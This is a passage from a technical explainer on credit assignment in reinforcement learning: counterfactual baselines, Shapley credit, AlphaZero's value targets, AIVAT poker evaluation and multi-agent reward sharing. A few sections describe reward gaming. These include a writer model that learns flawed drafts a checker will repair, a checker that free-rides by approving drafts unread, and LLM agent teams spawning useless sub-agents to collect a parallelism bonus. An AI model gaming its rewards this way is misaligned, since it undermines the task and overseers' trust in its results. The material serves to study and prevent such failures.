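Meulemans and colleagues tested this on a track where an agent can pick up a key at the start, then collects apples of varying value, and finally needs the key to reach a treasure. The description of each situation includes whether the agent has the key, so the older method also credits picking up the key for the apples. With 100 steps between the key and the treasure and exact probabilities, COCOA learned to collect the treasure almost immediately, while the older method barely improved on REINFORCE. COCOA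 also learned faster than the other methods when neural networks estimated the probabilities.

The simplest version identifies an outcome by the size of its reward, so it cannot distinguish outcomes with equal rewards. It did worse when some apples were worth as much as the treasure, while a version that learned to recognize the rewarding object still worked. The stub problem can also return if every situation gives a slightly different reward, because the amount then reveals the situation.

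### Using later events as a baseline

COCOA averages over everything that might have happened, but sometimes a trainer can see how chance affected a particular run. In an example from Mesnard and colleagues, Alice joins a football game with children she has never met. She makes mistakes, but her teammate Megan is an excellent player and scores the winning goal. Rewarding the win would reinforce Alice's mistakes. An ordinary baseline doesn't correct for Megan's skill, because nobody knew before the game how good she was.

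Alice's actions don't affect Megan's ability, so the trainer can include it in the baseline afterwards. Suppose that strong and weak teammates are equally common, and that Alice's team wins 85% of games with a strong one and 25% with a weak one. The ordinary baseline is 0.55, so a win gives Alice's actions a credit of 0.45. Once the trainer knows that Megan is strong, the baseline rises to 0.85 and the credit for a win falls to 0.15. Adjusting the baseline for the teammate's ability in every game reduces the variance of the credit by about 36%.

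The baseline can safely use later information, Φ, if Φ is independent of the action in the given situation. The baseline then contributes nothing to the average update for each value of Φ, for the same reason as an ordinary baseline. Mesnard and colleagues prove that the variance of the advantage estimate can't be higher than with the ordinary baseline.

If Φ does carry information about the action, the average update can point the wrong way. Suppose Alice runs forward half the time and stays back otherwise. Megan gets a clear shot in 80% of games when Alice runs forward and 20% when she stays back, but running forward also leaves a gap in the defense. The team's chances of winning are as follows.

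| Alice's choice | Megan gets a clear shot | Megan gets no clear shot |
|---|---|---|
| Run forward | 70% | 20% |
| Stay back | 80% | 30% |

Running forward wins 60% of games overall and staying back wins 40%, so running forward has an advantage of +0.1. But suppose the trainer uses Megan's clear shot in the baseline. The average win rate is 72% in games with a clear shot and 28% in games without one. The average credit for running forward becomes

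0.8 × (0.70 − 0.72) + 0.2 × (0.20 − 0.28) = −0.032

and the credit for staying back becomes +0.032. Training would teach Alice to stay back, because the baseline has subtracted the shots she created as if they were luck. A baseline that included the final score would be worse still. It would predict every result perfectly, all the credits would be zero and Alice would learn nothing. Mesnard and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness.

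A trainer can correct the bias by multiplying the baseline by π(a | s) / P(a | s, Φ). In this example, the credit for running forward goes back to +0.1. But the correction can add so much variance that the later information no longer helps. Mesnard and colleagues therefore train a network to produce a summary of the rest of the run that predicts the return but doesn't help another network predict which action the agent took.

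In one test, the agent had to match a number and received a noisy reward. As the noise increased, the ordinary policy gradient did much worse, while the method was generally unaffected. With very little noise, though, the method did somewhat worse, because the summary still contained some information about the action, which made the agent's own successes look like chance. Weakening the independence requirement made performance fall dramatically.

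Mesnard and colleagues' method also quickly solved a harder key-and-door task, where each apple was worth 1 or 10 at random and opening the door was worth only 1. It beat both versions of hindsight credit assignment, and an ordinary method needed about three billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door. When every apple was worth 1, the ordinary method and theirs both solved the task perfectly.

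Trainers can sometimes choose the later information by hand. For example, *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) measures one agent's help against the result its partner gets without it. That result doesn't depend on what the first agent did.

### Replaying the run

With a simulator, a trainer can change an action and see what happens. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) replays a finished run with some of its actions replaced by actions from a comparison policy, which during training is the agent's own policy. Whenever the replay reaches the same situation and action as the original at the same step, the simulator reuses what followed; otherwise it draws a new random event.

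Let f(Z) be the original return minus the average return when the trainer replaces the set of actions Z. To divide the difference between several actions, Li and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. It adds the actions to Z one at a time and averages each action's effect on f over all possible orders. With two actions, the credit for the first is

½ × [f(first) + f(both) − f(second)]

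In the lucky raffle run, replacing only the choice of raffle gives an average of $80. In half the replays, the agent picks the poor raffle again and repeats the $100 win. In the other half, it picks the good raffle and has a 60% chance of reaching the final, where it repeats the win. So f(first) is 20. Similar calculations give 30 for replacing only the gamble and 44 for replacing both. The poor raffle therefore gets a credit of +17 and the gamble gets +27.

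Pan and Schölkopf's method gave the same choices −7 and −5. The results differ because Li and colleagues measure what caused the outcome, and the gamble helped cause the $100 win, though that doesn't make it a good decision. Over all runs that start with the poor raffle, the two credits add up to −7 on average, and Li and colleagues prove that using their credits as rewards leaves the best policy unchanged. But the advantages are better for judging the decisions in a single run.

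The credits also depend on the comparison policy. Li and colleagues show this with a 13-step task in which an agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. Nearly every step gets similar credit when the comparison policy acts randomly. If that policy instead already moves in the right direction but ignores walls, the steps after the door get almost no credit.

### A skill branch and a luck branch

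Li and colleagues' main test has 100 steps, but at most two of the agent's actions affect its reward. The first chooses between a skill branch and a luck branch. On the skill branch, the last action earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. On the luck branch, a coin toss near the start decides whether the agent gets about 1 or nothing, whatever it does next. An agent that has learned the right last action earns twice as much on average from the skill branch as from the luck branch, but one that still chooses its last action at random earns the same on average from both.

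Li and colleagues expected methods that can't carry a delayed reward back over 100 steps to end up choosing the luck branch. They compared PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update, with a version of PPO trained on their credits. They also tested REINFORCE and eight earlier credit-assignment methods, with 50 runs in each condition. A run succeeded if, for 200 episodes in a row, the agent chose the best action more than 90% of the time when its choice mattered.

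The ranking of the methods depended on the noise in the rewards. Without noise, several of the other methods matched or beat the Shapley version, which lost some accuracy because it used only one replay per run. Hindsight credit assignment failed even without noise, because both branches end in the same observation, so the ending can't be used to infer which branch the agent chose. When the experimenters added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward, the Shapley version did best and all the others got worse. REINFORCE and PPO both failed, as Li and colleagues had predicted.

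The benefit was clearer in a simpler task, where only the first of 100 actions affected the final reward and the noise had a standard deviation of 10. The Shapley version succeeded in every run, compared with about 58% for REINFORCE and 5% for PPO. Replay doubled the simulation per episode, but the method needed only about a quarter as many episodes, so it used about half as much simulation overall.

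The advantage is smaller when rewards are frequent and immediate or the environment is predictable. Replays also become less useful when success requires a long series of correct actions. In a task where one wrong move ended the run with a smaller reward, only the Shapley version still worked beyond 10 steps, but it got worse as the chain grew longer because most replays broke the chain and earned nothing. It used fewer episodes than the other methods but not less simulation, because it needed 16 replays per run. It also needed a memory that favored runs containing important actions.

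All these tests used small artificial environments. The method requires a simulator that can return to an earlier situation. Even with one, a replay no longer shares the original run's random events once it departs from that run, so the noise they would have canceled returns.

### When the chance event is another player's move

These methods can treat opponents and teammates as part of the environment, but they don't then count all of those players' mistakes as luck. In the earlier example of the undefended queen, suppose the position is worth zero before the agent's move. If opponents take the queen nine times in ten, a win after leaving it undefended splits into −0.8 for skill and +1.8 for luck. If they never take it and the position is still worth zero, the same win counts as +1 for skill and nothing for luck. The luck term measures only how far the opponent departed from its usual play,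 so subtracting it can't remove the credit an agent gets from a mistake the opponent always makes.

The trainer also can't simply add the opponent's mistake to the baseline. The opponent can overlook an undefended queen only if the agent leaves one, so the mistake carries information about the agent's action, just as Megan's clear shot did. The trainer can safely include the opponent's general strength if it doesn't depend on the agent's moves. Including it makes the credit less noisy, but doesn't show what the move would be worth against someone who would take the queen.

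## What is learned from a win that the opponent's blunder caused?

A program that wins because its opponent blundered learns to value the position it won from, even if the opponent could have won instead. In self-play, where a program trains by playing against itself, the opponent gets better at punishing mistakes as training goes on. But it also shares the program's blind spots, so some mistakes may go unpunished for a long time.

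### One result for every position

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess, shogi and Go by self-play, starting from random moves. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a network with two outputs. For each position, it gives a probability p(a) for every move a and a value v, which predicts the result z for the player to move (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss). Apart from a penalty on large weights, training minimizes

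(z − v)² − Σ π(a) × log p(a)

where π(a) reflects how often a tree search tried move a. The first term pulls the value towards the final result, and the second pulls the move probabilities towards the search's preferences.

Every position in a game gets its value target from the same final result. If the program leaves its queen undefended but wins because the opponent doesn't notice, that position's target is +1 even though the program was losing.

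The earlier opponents miss the capture one time in ten, so the average target against them is −0.8, while the value against perfect play is −1. *A0C* (2018), which adapts AlphaZero to continuous actions, calls the final result an unbiased but high-variance target. The result is unbiased only as an estimate of how the current players will finish the game.

### What search corrects

A lucky win distorts AlphaZero's move probabilities less than its value estimates. AlphaGo's policy network was trained directly on wins and losses, but AlphaZero's move probabilities are trained on the results of a search that simulates continuations before each move. If the simulations include the capture of the queen, and the network rates the resulting position as bad, the search will try the blunder less often. Training then makes the blunder less probable even if the program won the game.

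The search depends on the value network to judge the positions it reaches, though. In *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels*, Zhou and Riis (2023) explain that wrong labels can distort the network's values, and a search that uses those values then gives the policy bad targets. They think this usually corrects itself as the players improve, and that some wrong labels may even help by encouraging exploration.

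Their experiments concerned a harder case, games such as Nim, where removing one more counter can turn a win into a loss. They trained a small network to tell whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones, with some of the training labels wrong. With strings of length 100, more than 5% wrong labels impeded learning. This was a simulation of self-play rather than actual games, and wrong labels should do less harm in chess, because search can often find the best move without the network learning such a rule.

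Noise is a separate problem. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) points out that a game produces a new search target at every position but only one independent result. Its method, Go-Exploit, starts games from positions throughout the game tree, so they finish sooner. In Connect Four, it completed over 323 games per learning step, compared with 147 for AlphaZero. This gives the network more independent results, but they still come from the same imperfect players.

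### Replacing the final result

Some programs learn from a different value target. *A0C* uses the search's own estimate of the position, and *Understanding Training against Q as Knowledge Distillation* (Cyanogenoid, 2018) describes similar experiments for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program based on AlphaZero. The search's estimate doesn't depend on whether the opponent later blundered, but it inherits the value network's errors.

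Leela's developers also correct the game results. Their training games include deliberately induced blunders, so a player in a winning position may blunder and lose. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) mentions a "deblunder" function that corrects for this when processing the games.

A simpler method looks one move ahead and assumes that each player will choose the best move available. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, use the target

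target = max over moves a of [r − V(next position)]

where r is any immediate reward. The minus sign is there because V gives the next position's value for the other player. Suppose the network knows that taking the queen wins. The opponent's target in that position is then +1, which makes the position worth −1 to the program, whether or not the opponent noticed the capture in the actual game.

Boige and colleagues compared this method with AlphaZero in Connect Four and 7×7 Hex, where a solver can calculate the correct value of any position. The one-move method learned more accurate values in both games. Giving AlphaZero more search narrowed the gap, but 512 simulations per move did not close it. In matches against the 512-simulation version, the one-move method scored −0.09 in Connect Four and +0.38 in Hex, on a scale from −1 (losing every game) to +1 (winning every game). It needed at most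 7 network evaluations per move in Connect Four and 49 in Hex.

The two methods also explored differently, so wrong labels may not explain the whole gap in accuracy. On Othello and 9×9 Go, the method that looked only one move ahead lost to an AlphaZero-style program that used search, but that program played better when it used the values the one-move method had learned.

### How often does the wrong player win?

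In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) used exact solvers to find positions in Connect Four and Chomp where the player to move would lose against perfect play but went on to win. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it along with everything below and to the right, and whoever has to take the top-left square loses.

The study compared a standard AlphaZero system with one that was also trained on the moves the solver identified as best. This extra supervision changed only the training of the move probabilities, and the value targets still came from final results. In Chomp, the study also tested a version that received several recent positions as input instead of one. Each version played 60 complete games against itself.

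| Game | Version | Lost positions later won | Best move chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Standard | 117 of 814 (14.4%) | 78.5% |
| Connect Four | With solver supervision | 150 of 863 (17.4%) | 84.9% |
| Chomp, 9×10 | Standard | 15 of 487 (3.1%) | 60.9% |
| Chomp, 9×10 | With recent positions | 6 of 272 (2.2%) | 48.3% |
| Chomp, 9×10 | With solver supervision | 149 of 1,065 (14.0%) | 94.8% |
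| Chomp, 10×11 | Standard | 21 of 484 (4.3%) | 47.4% |
| Chomp, 10×11 | With recent positions | 3 of 317 (0.9%) | 46.3% |
| Chomp, 10×11 | With solver supervision | 0 of 793 (0%) | 100% |

Solver supervision improved the moves in every case, but lost positions turned into wins more often in two of the three games. The timing of mistakes probably explains the result on the 9×10 board. With solver supervision, 34 of the 60 games were perfect, and in the other 26 the first mistake came at about the thirteenth move. By then, the second player had faced about six lost positions. If that player then won, all of them would count as lost positions turned into wins.

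The low figures for the standard system in Chomp are also misleading, because they leave out winning positions that the player went on to lose. Chomp has no draws, so a player who misses a win gives the opponent a winning position. Only one player can win the game, so the final result mislabels one of the two positions. On the 9×10 board, the standard system missed the win in 313 of 800 winning positions. Two consecutive misses can share one mislabeled position, so this means roughly 150 or more wrong labels, compared with the 15 in the table.

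These games came from finished models, so they don't show how many labels were wrong during training or how much harm the wrong labels did. Positions from the same game share a result, so the 814 Connect Four positions are much weaker evidence than 814 separate games would be.

The better moves did not always carry over to unfamiliar positions. On the 10×11 Chomp board, the solver-supervised system played all 60 games perfectly from the usual start, but it found a winning move in only 29 of 35 positions reached by random play. The standard system found a winning move in 14 of those 35 positions. In Connect Four, solver supervision raised the number of best moves in such positions from 33 to 43 out of 56.

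### Correcting a poker result

No practical solver can give the exact value of every decision in full-scale poker, and the cards add a great deal of luck. In 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands against the program Claudico and won by a large margin, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that gets more information from each hand by correcting the result for chance events and for the actions of any player whose strategy is known.

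In its simplest form, the estimate for a hand is

result + Σ (average value before a choice − value after it)

The sum covers each deal of the cards and each action by a player with a known strategy. The values come from a separate value function, which need not be accurate.

Burch and colleagues give an example from Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player puts in one chip at the start. Player 1 gets a queen and player 2 a king, and neither bets before the shared card, a jack, is revealed. Player 1 then checks (declines to bet), player 2 bets four chips, and player 1 calls and loses five chips in total.

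Suppose player 1 always checks with a queen, then calls a bet half the time and folds otherwise. The corrections below use made-up values.

| Event | Average value before | Value after | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against king | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Jack as the shared card | −2 | −2.5 | +0.5 |
| Player 1 calls | −3 | −5 | +2 |

The −2 before the shared card is the average over the four remaining cards, which are worth −2.5 for each jack, +3 for the queen and −6 for the king. The −3 before the call is the average of −5 for calling and −1 for folding. The corrected result is −5 + 2 + 0.5 + 2 = −0.5, so most of the five-chip loss was bad luck. The remaining −0.5 comes from player 2's bet, which lowered player 1's expected result from −2.5 to −3.

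If player 2 had mistakenly checked instead, player 1 would have lost only one chip, and the estimate would have been −1 + 2 + 0.5 = +1.5. AIVAT's estimate therefore includes the effect of the opponent's mistake. If player 2's strategy were available, AIVAT could also remove the effect of chance in player 2's choices, but habitual mistakes would still affect the estimate, as they do when a return is split into skill and luck.

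The corrections don't change the expected result. If a choice a has probability σ(a) and value u(a), the average correction is

Σ σ(a) × [average u − u(a)] = average u − average u = 0

This is true even if the values are wrong, although bad values remove less of the noise. The full method also averages over the cards player 1 could have held, weighted by how likely player 1 was to play the same way with each. It can do this because player 2 couldn't see player 1's card and so would have acted the same way whichever card it was.

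In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation per hand from 25.96 to 8.10 chips. The number of hands needed for a given precision is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so AIVAT needs less than a tenth as many. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) used a benchmark with AIVAT corrections to measure how much expert guidance reduced language models' losses at poker.

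The proof assumes that the value function doesn't depend on the hands being evaluated. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) broke this assumption by tuning the values to 10,000 published hands played by the poker program Pluribus and human professionals. They didn't have Pluribus's strategy, so they used a version of the method that corrects only for the cards. With the tuned values, they could "prove" that each of the 14 players had won, and also that each had lost, with p-values below 10⁻⁶⁰. Evaluators should therefore fix the value function before looking at the results.

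Kim and Sandholm consider the original evaluation of Pluribus correct. Pluribus had lost 70 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand, but AIVAT estimated its expected result as a gain of 48 thousandths, with a standard error of 25. Kim and Sandholm also found that their own method needed 43% fewer hands when it gave less weight to uncertain estimates, though this weighting can introduce bias.

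### Weak, strong and equal opponents

AIVAT makes results less noisy, but the choice of opponent still determines which mistakes go unpunished. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (Zhang, Rong and colleagues, 2025) tested this choice with a small language model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, on six games including Connect Four and Nim. The model trained against a player that moved at random, tree-search players of various strengths, or itself. Each move's score was the share of games won after making it in the same situation, and training encouraged moves that scored above 50%.

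Before training, the model won about 57% of games against the random player but only 5% against the strongest tree search. With a fixed 50% threshold, bad moves can look good against a weak opponent, and nearly every move can look bad against a strong one. Self-play gave the most balanced mix of good and bad scores and the largest improvement against four test opponents. Repeating examples from games against a weak tree search to match the number from self-play made performance worse.

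*SPIRAL* (2025) trained language models on two-player games to improve their general reasoning. It also found that self-play worked better than training against a fixed opponent. Models that always faced the same opponent learned to exploit its strategy, like the program that learned to set a trap for careless opponents.

*GameSmith* (2026) expanded *SPIRAL*'s three games to 336 variants. It uses the estimated expected return from each position as a baseline, but a bad move can still get credit if the opponent fails to exploit it. Training Qwen3-4B-Base on a larger model's self-play games raised its average score on 13 benchmarks from 45.5% to 62.5%, and self-play with the new credit method raised it to 64.9%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the larger model's games.

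### When exploiting mistakes is the goal

Sometimes a program can win only if its opponent makes mistakes. In odds games, for example, a strong chess program starts without one of its pieces to make the game fairer for a human. If every move loses against perfect play, a perfect solver that reports only wins and losses rates them all the same. To choose a good move, the program also needs information about which positions people find difficult.

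Leela Chess Zero (2024) reports a substantial gain in strength at knight odds after training on games against an engine that imitated strong human players. The program also has a "contempt" setting, which takes the difference in playing strength into account when choosing moves. A later challenge offered a prize to the first player to win at least ten games against its odds bot and finish with more wins than losses. Leela Chess Zero (2026) predicted that winning the prize would probably take a grandmaster who had been rated above 2700.

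A strategy that exploits an opponent can itself be exploited, as a blog post on the chess site Lichess illustrates with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose someone plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper then wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of +0.25 per round, while choosing at random averages zero. But if the opponent notices and switches to scissors, always playing paper loses every round.

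## Who gets the credit when a team shares one reward?

When a team shares one reward, every member gets credit for what the others did. Each agent can still learn the right behavior over many runs, but in a single run it can be rewarded for a bad contribution. A good teammate can also make up for an agent's mistakes so well that they have almost no effect on the reward, which gives training little basis for correcting them.

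Suppose one language model writes drafts and another checks them. The writer produces sound and flawed drafts equally often. Sound drafts succeed 90% of the time. Flawed drafts succeed if the checker repairs them, which it does 50% of the time, and fail otherwise. Both agents receive 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The team succeeds in 70% of runs, and the trainer uses 0.7 as the baseline.

When the checker repairs a flawed draft, the writer's credit is 1 − 0.7 = +0.3. The true advantage of a flawed draft is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, so the credit has the wrong sign. This is common, since about 36% of the team's successes begin with a flawed draft. The average is still right, because the unrepaired drafts get −0.7:

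flawed: 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × (−0.7) = −0.2

sound: 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × (−0.7) = +0.2

The +0.3 combines two changes. The team's chance of success fell from 0.7 to 0.5 when the writer handed over a flawed draft, and rose from 0.5 to 1 when the checker repaired it. The writer contributed −0.2 and the checker +0.5, but the shared reward credits each of them with +0.3.

### A better checker hides the writer's mistakes

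If the checker repairs a proportion c of flawed drafts, the advantage of a flawed draft is

c − (0.9 + c) / 2 = −(0.9 − c) / 2

This shrinks towards zero as c approaches 0.9. The last column of the table gives the number of runs after which the useful part of the writer's total update is as large as the random part. It uses the same one-weight policy as the earlier example with options A and B.

| Flawed drafts repaired | Team's success rate | Advantage of a flawed draft | Runs needed |
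|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% | −0.45 | fewer than 1 |
| 50% | 70% | −0.20 | about 4 |
| 80% | 85% | −0.05 | 50 |
| 88% | 89% | −0.01 | about 980 |

If the checker repaired 95% of flawed drafts, flawed drafts would succeed more often than sound ones, and training would teach the writer to produce flawed drafts. The checker could reach that rate if it worked harder on drafts that looked suspicious.

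The writer learns behavior that works only while the checker is there. Suppose that sound drafts are longer and a length penalty takes 0.05 off the writer's reward for each one. With a checker that repairs 88% of flawed drafts, the writer's expected reward is 0.85 for a sound draft and 0.88 for a flawed one, so it learns to produce only flawed drafts. The team still succeeds 88% of the time, but if the company then removes the checker to save money, every draft will fail. A writer trained alone would have learned to write sound drafts, because its expected reward would have been 0.85 for a sound draft and 0 for a flawed one.

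### Comparing an agent with its alternatives

Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, compare shared reward to stock options, which work better in small companies because employees of a large one can hardly see how their own work affects the share price. They propose paying each agent a difference reward instead:

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z with agent i's action replaced by a default)

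Here z is the set of everyone's actions and G is the team's reward. The second term doesn't depend on what agent i did, so any change in agent i's action that raises Dᵢ raises the team's reward by the same amount. Wolpert and Tumer call this the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film, because the default can be the agent's absence.

The writer's difference reward depends on the choice of default. Assume that whether the checker is attentive in a given run doesn't depend on the draft, and that it makes no difference to sound drafts. If the default is no draft at all, the team would have scored 0, so the writer's difference reward is the same as the shared reward. If the default is a flawed draft, every flawed draft gets 0 whether or not it is repaired, so the writer no longer gets credit for a lucky repair. Sound drafts then get 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 on average.

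Another version, the aristocrat utility, subtracts the average over all the actions the agent might have taken:

AUᵢ = G(z) − Σ πᵢ(a) × G(z with agent i's action replaced by a)

When the checker is attentive, a flawed draft scores 1 and a sound one averages 0.9, so the baseline is 0.95 and a repaired draft gets +0.05 credit instead of +0.3. When the checker is inattentive, a flawed draft gets 0 − 0.45 = −0.45. The two credits average −0.2, which is the correct average for a flawed draft. The repaired draft's credit is still slightly positive because a flawed draft scores higher on average than a sound one when the checker is attentive.

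In *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Wolpert and Tumer compared shared and difference rewards on 60 agents choosing which nights to visit a bar that is unpleasant when nearly empty or overcrowded. Shared reward did poorly in every version of the problem. A difference reward with an average choice as its default did well in all of them, but one with attending every night as its default did badly when agents could attend only a few nights.

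COMA, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, makes a similar comparison using a critic, a network that predicts the team's reward. As Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, describe it, the critic sees what all the agents do and estimates the value Q of each action open to one of them while the others' actions stay fixed. The agent's credit is

Q(its action, others' actions) − Σ πᵢ(a) × Q(a, others' actions)

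The sum is COMA's counterfactual baseline. In a pipeline, the writer finishes before the checker acts, so the natural equivalent uses Q = 0.9 for a sound draft and 0.5 for a flawed one. A flawed draft then gets 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2 even in a run where the checker repairs it, because the calculation uses the predicted reward instead of the actual one.

This method is only as accurate as the critic's predictions. If the critic wrongly predicts that flawed drafts succeed 95% of the time, their credit becomes 0.95 − 0.925 = +0.025, and the error lasts until the critic improves. The number of possible action combinations also grows quickly with team size, which makes the critic's task harder. Ten agents with four actions each have 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations, and the messages a language model might write are too many to list.

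### Dividing the result between agents

The Shapley value, which the replay method for single agents used to divide credit between actions, can also divide a team's result between its members. For a team of n agents, agent i's share is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every group S that leaves out agent i, |S| is the size of the group and v(S) is what that group would achieve alone. With two agents, the writer's share is the average of what it achieves alone and what it adds to the checker.

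Suppose the checker can do nothing without a draft. When it repairs a flawed draft, v(writer) is 0 and v(both) is 1, so each agent gets 0.5. When a sound draft succeeds, the writer gets 1 and the checker gets 0. The writer's average share is 0.575. If the trainer uses that average as the writer's baseline, the writer gets 0.5 − 0.575 = −0.075 for a repaired draft, which is correctly negative for that single run because the draft was flawed.

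But the average credit for a flawed draft is now −0.325, a larger penalty than the true −0.2, because half of the writer's share depends on how well it would do alone. If the checker repaired 95% of flawed drafts, Shapley credit would still favor sound drafts, even though flawed ones would serve the team slightly better. A difference reward never creates this conflict between the writer's credit and the team's result. Shapley credit may still be worth using if the checker might leave. With an 88% repair rate, the shared reward differs by only 0.02 between sound and flawed drafts, while the Shapley share differs by 0.46.

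Cost is the other drawback. A team of ten has 1,024 possible groups, counting the empty one, and each needs a value.

### Free-riding

An agent free-rides when it contributes little but receives the same reward as its teammates. In the example, a checker that approves every draft without reading it gets +0.3 whenever a sound draft succeeds, the same as if it had read the draft carefully.

In economics, partners free-ride because they split the proceeds. If an hour's work costs a partner $6 and adds $10 to the joint output, a partner who receives half gets only $5 and has no reason to do it. Rasmusen (1987) discusses a contract that pays nobody if output falls below the efficient level. If output falls slightly short, though, all the partners would rather cancel the contract and share the output, so they have to promise in advance to give it to an outsider.

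A trainer doesn't have this problem, because it can copy the full reward to every agent. If careful checking raises the team's success rate by 25 percentage points, the checker receives the whole gain. Free-riding can still develop if effort lowers the agent's own reward, as with the length penalty, or if the effect of that effort is too small to detect among the effects of everyone else's.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) lists free-riding among five recurring ways in which teams of LLM agents exploit their rewards. It cites SHARP, which uses Shapley credit to counter free-riding. A coordinating agent can also exploit a bonus for parallel work by creating sub-agents that do nothing useful. When training Kimi K2.5, Moonshot gave the coordinating agent one bonus for parallel work and another for sub-agents that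 finished, then reduced both to zero before training ended so that only the task result counted.

### Help that nobody sees

Agents that share a reward also have to learn to help each other, which is difficult when they can't see that they've been helped. Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, built a small grid world with two agents, two locked doors and one key. An agent earns a reward for opening its own door, and both earn a larger one if both doors open, so whoever uses the key first has to drop it for the other. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it, so one that finds the key can't tell whether its partner left it there, which makes the dropped key a "hidden gift".

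Malenfant and Richards tested nine learning methods, including COMA. All of them ended up earning the collective reward less often than agents acting at random, and COMA's agents no longer reliably earned even their individual rewards. Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open did not help. Ordinary policy-gradient agents learned to share the key when they also received their own last action as an input, although their success varied a lot between runs. The specialized multi-agent methods still failed with the same information.

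The recipient's ignorance therefore can't be the whole problem. An agent can't work out who left the key from its own last action, but if it dropped the key itself, it can store that information and connect it with the later reward. But dropping the key brings no reward until the partner has learned to use it. Malenfant and Richards made cooperation more reliable by adding a correction to the policy gradient that accounts for how the collective reward depends on the partner's changing policy.

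### Replacing one message and rerunning the rest

Teams of language models that communicate in writing have an advantage over agents in a physical world, because a trainer can return to an earlier point and try a different message. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, use this in a method called C3. It keeps the record of a run up to one agent's message, has that agent write several alternatives, and lets the rest of the team finish the run several times from each one. If Qⱼ is the average final reward after message j, then

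credit of message j = Qⱼ − average Q of the other messages

Suppose C3 samples two drafts from the writer. A flawed draft's credit averages 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 if the other draft is sound, and 0 if the other is also flawed. The two cases are equally likely, so its overall average is −0.2. With four reruns from each of a sound and a flawed draft, the sound draft scores higher about 83% of the time, the flawed draft scores higher about 4% of the time, and they tie otherwise.

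This works only if the rerun starts from the same situation as the original, so the written record must contain everything that affects what happens next, including tool results, the agents' memories and the choice of who acts. If something random is missing, the system can draw it again from the right distribution, though this adds noise. But if the checker keeps private notes on the writer's past errors, or an agent has already changed an outside database, restoring the text doesn't restore the situation. When the condition holds, Chen and colleagues call the credit exact, meaning that the reruns average out to the true advantage, although an estimate from a few reruns is still noisy.

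One test of C3 used a team in which a Reasoner writes a plan and an Actor solves the problem. C3's ranking of alternative plans, based on four reruns each, had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference based on 16 fresh reruns. A critic trained on the same kind of data reached 0.29. Two independent references had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so C3's score was close to the highest possible. The critic was a small network trained on 400 decisions. A larger network might do better, but two or four times as much data did not close the gap with C3.

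Messages were harder to rank in longer teams. For a given number of reruns, the noise in the credit depends on how much the results vary, not on the number of agents. But even exact credit is of little use for ranking messages that hardly affect the result. When the team also had a Verifier to check the Actor's answer, the variance in the true values of the Reasoner's plans was 0.014 instead of 0.077. Agreement between the rankings from two halves of the same set of reruns was then only 0.16, down from 0.64, and it was 0.01 at the start of a ten-agent chain. This looks like the writer's fading signal in real models, although the Actor's instructions also differed between the teams with and without the Verifier.

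Training with C3 raised the two-agent team's score on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, to 82.8%. The team reached 74.5% with MAGRPO, which gives every message in a run the same credit, and 69.3% with MAPPO, which uses a critic. C3's lead over MAGRPO averaged 8.28 points over five training runs, but the differences on three other tests were not statistically significant.

These scores come from tests that cut each message off at 512 tokens. With a limit of 2,048, the model scored 88.5% before any of this training, 88.9% after MAPPO and 89.5% after C3. MAGRPO reached 89.0% before its training broke down. Much of the 8.28 points may therefore come from learning to finish within the shorter limit. C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO at the longer limit because it regenerated only what came after the replaced message.

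### Removing an agent

CCPO, the method in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, removes an agent's contribution instead of replacing it. Its team has a Thinker, which writes out some reasoning, and a Solver, which gives the answer. The Thinker's credit is

result of the team − result of the Solver alone

If the team's result and the Solver's solo result are both correct, the Thinker gets no reward, so it can't free-ride on a capable Solver. The trainer can't remove the Solver in the same way, because nobody would be left to answer. The Solver's reward therefore combines the team's result with its own solo result.

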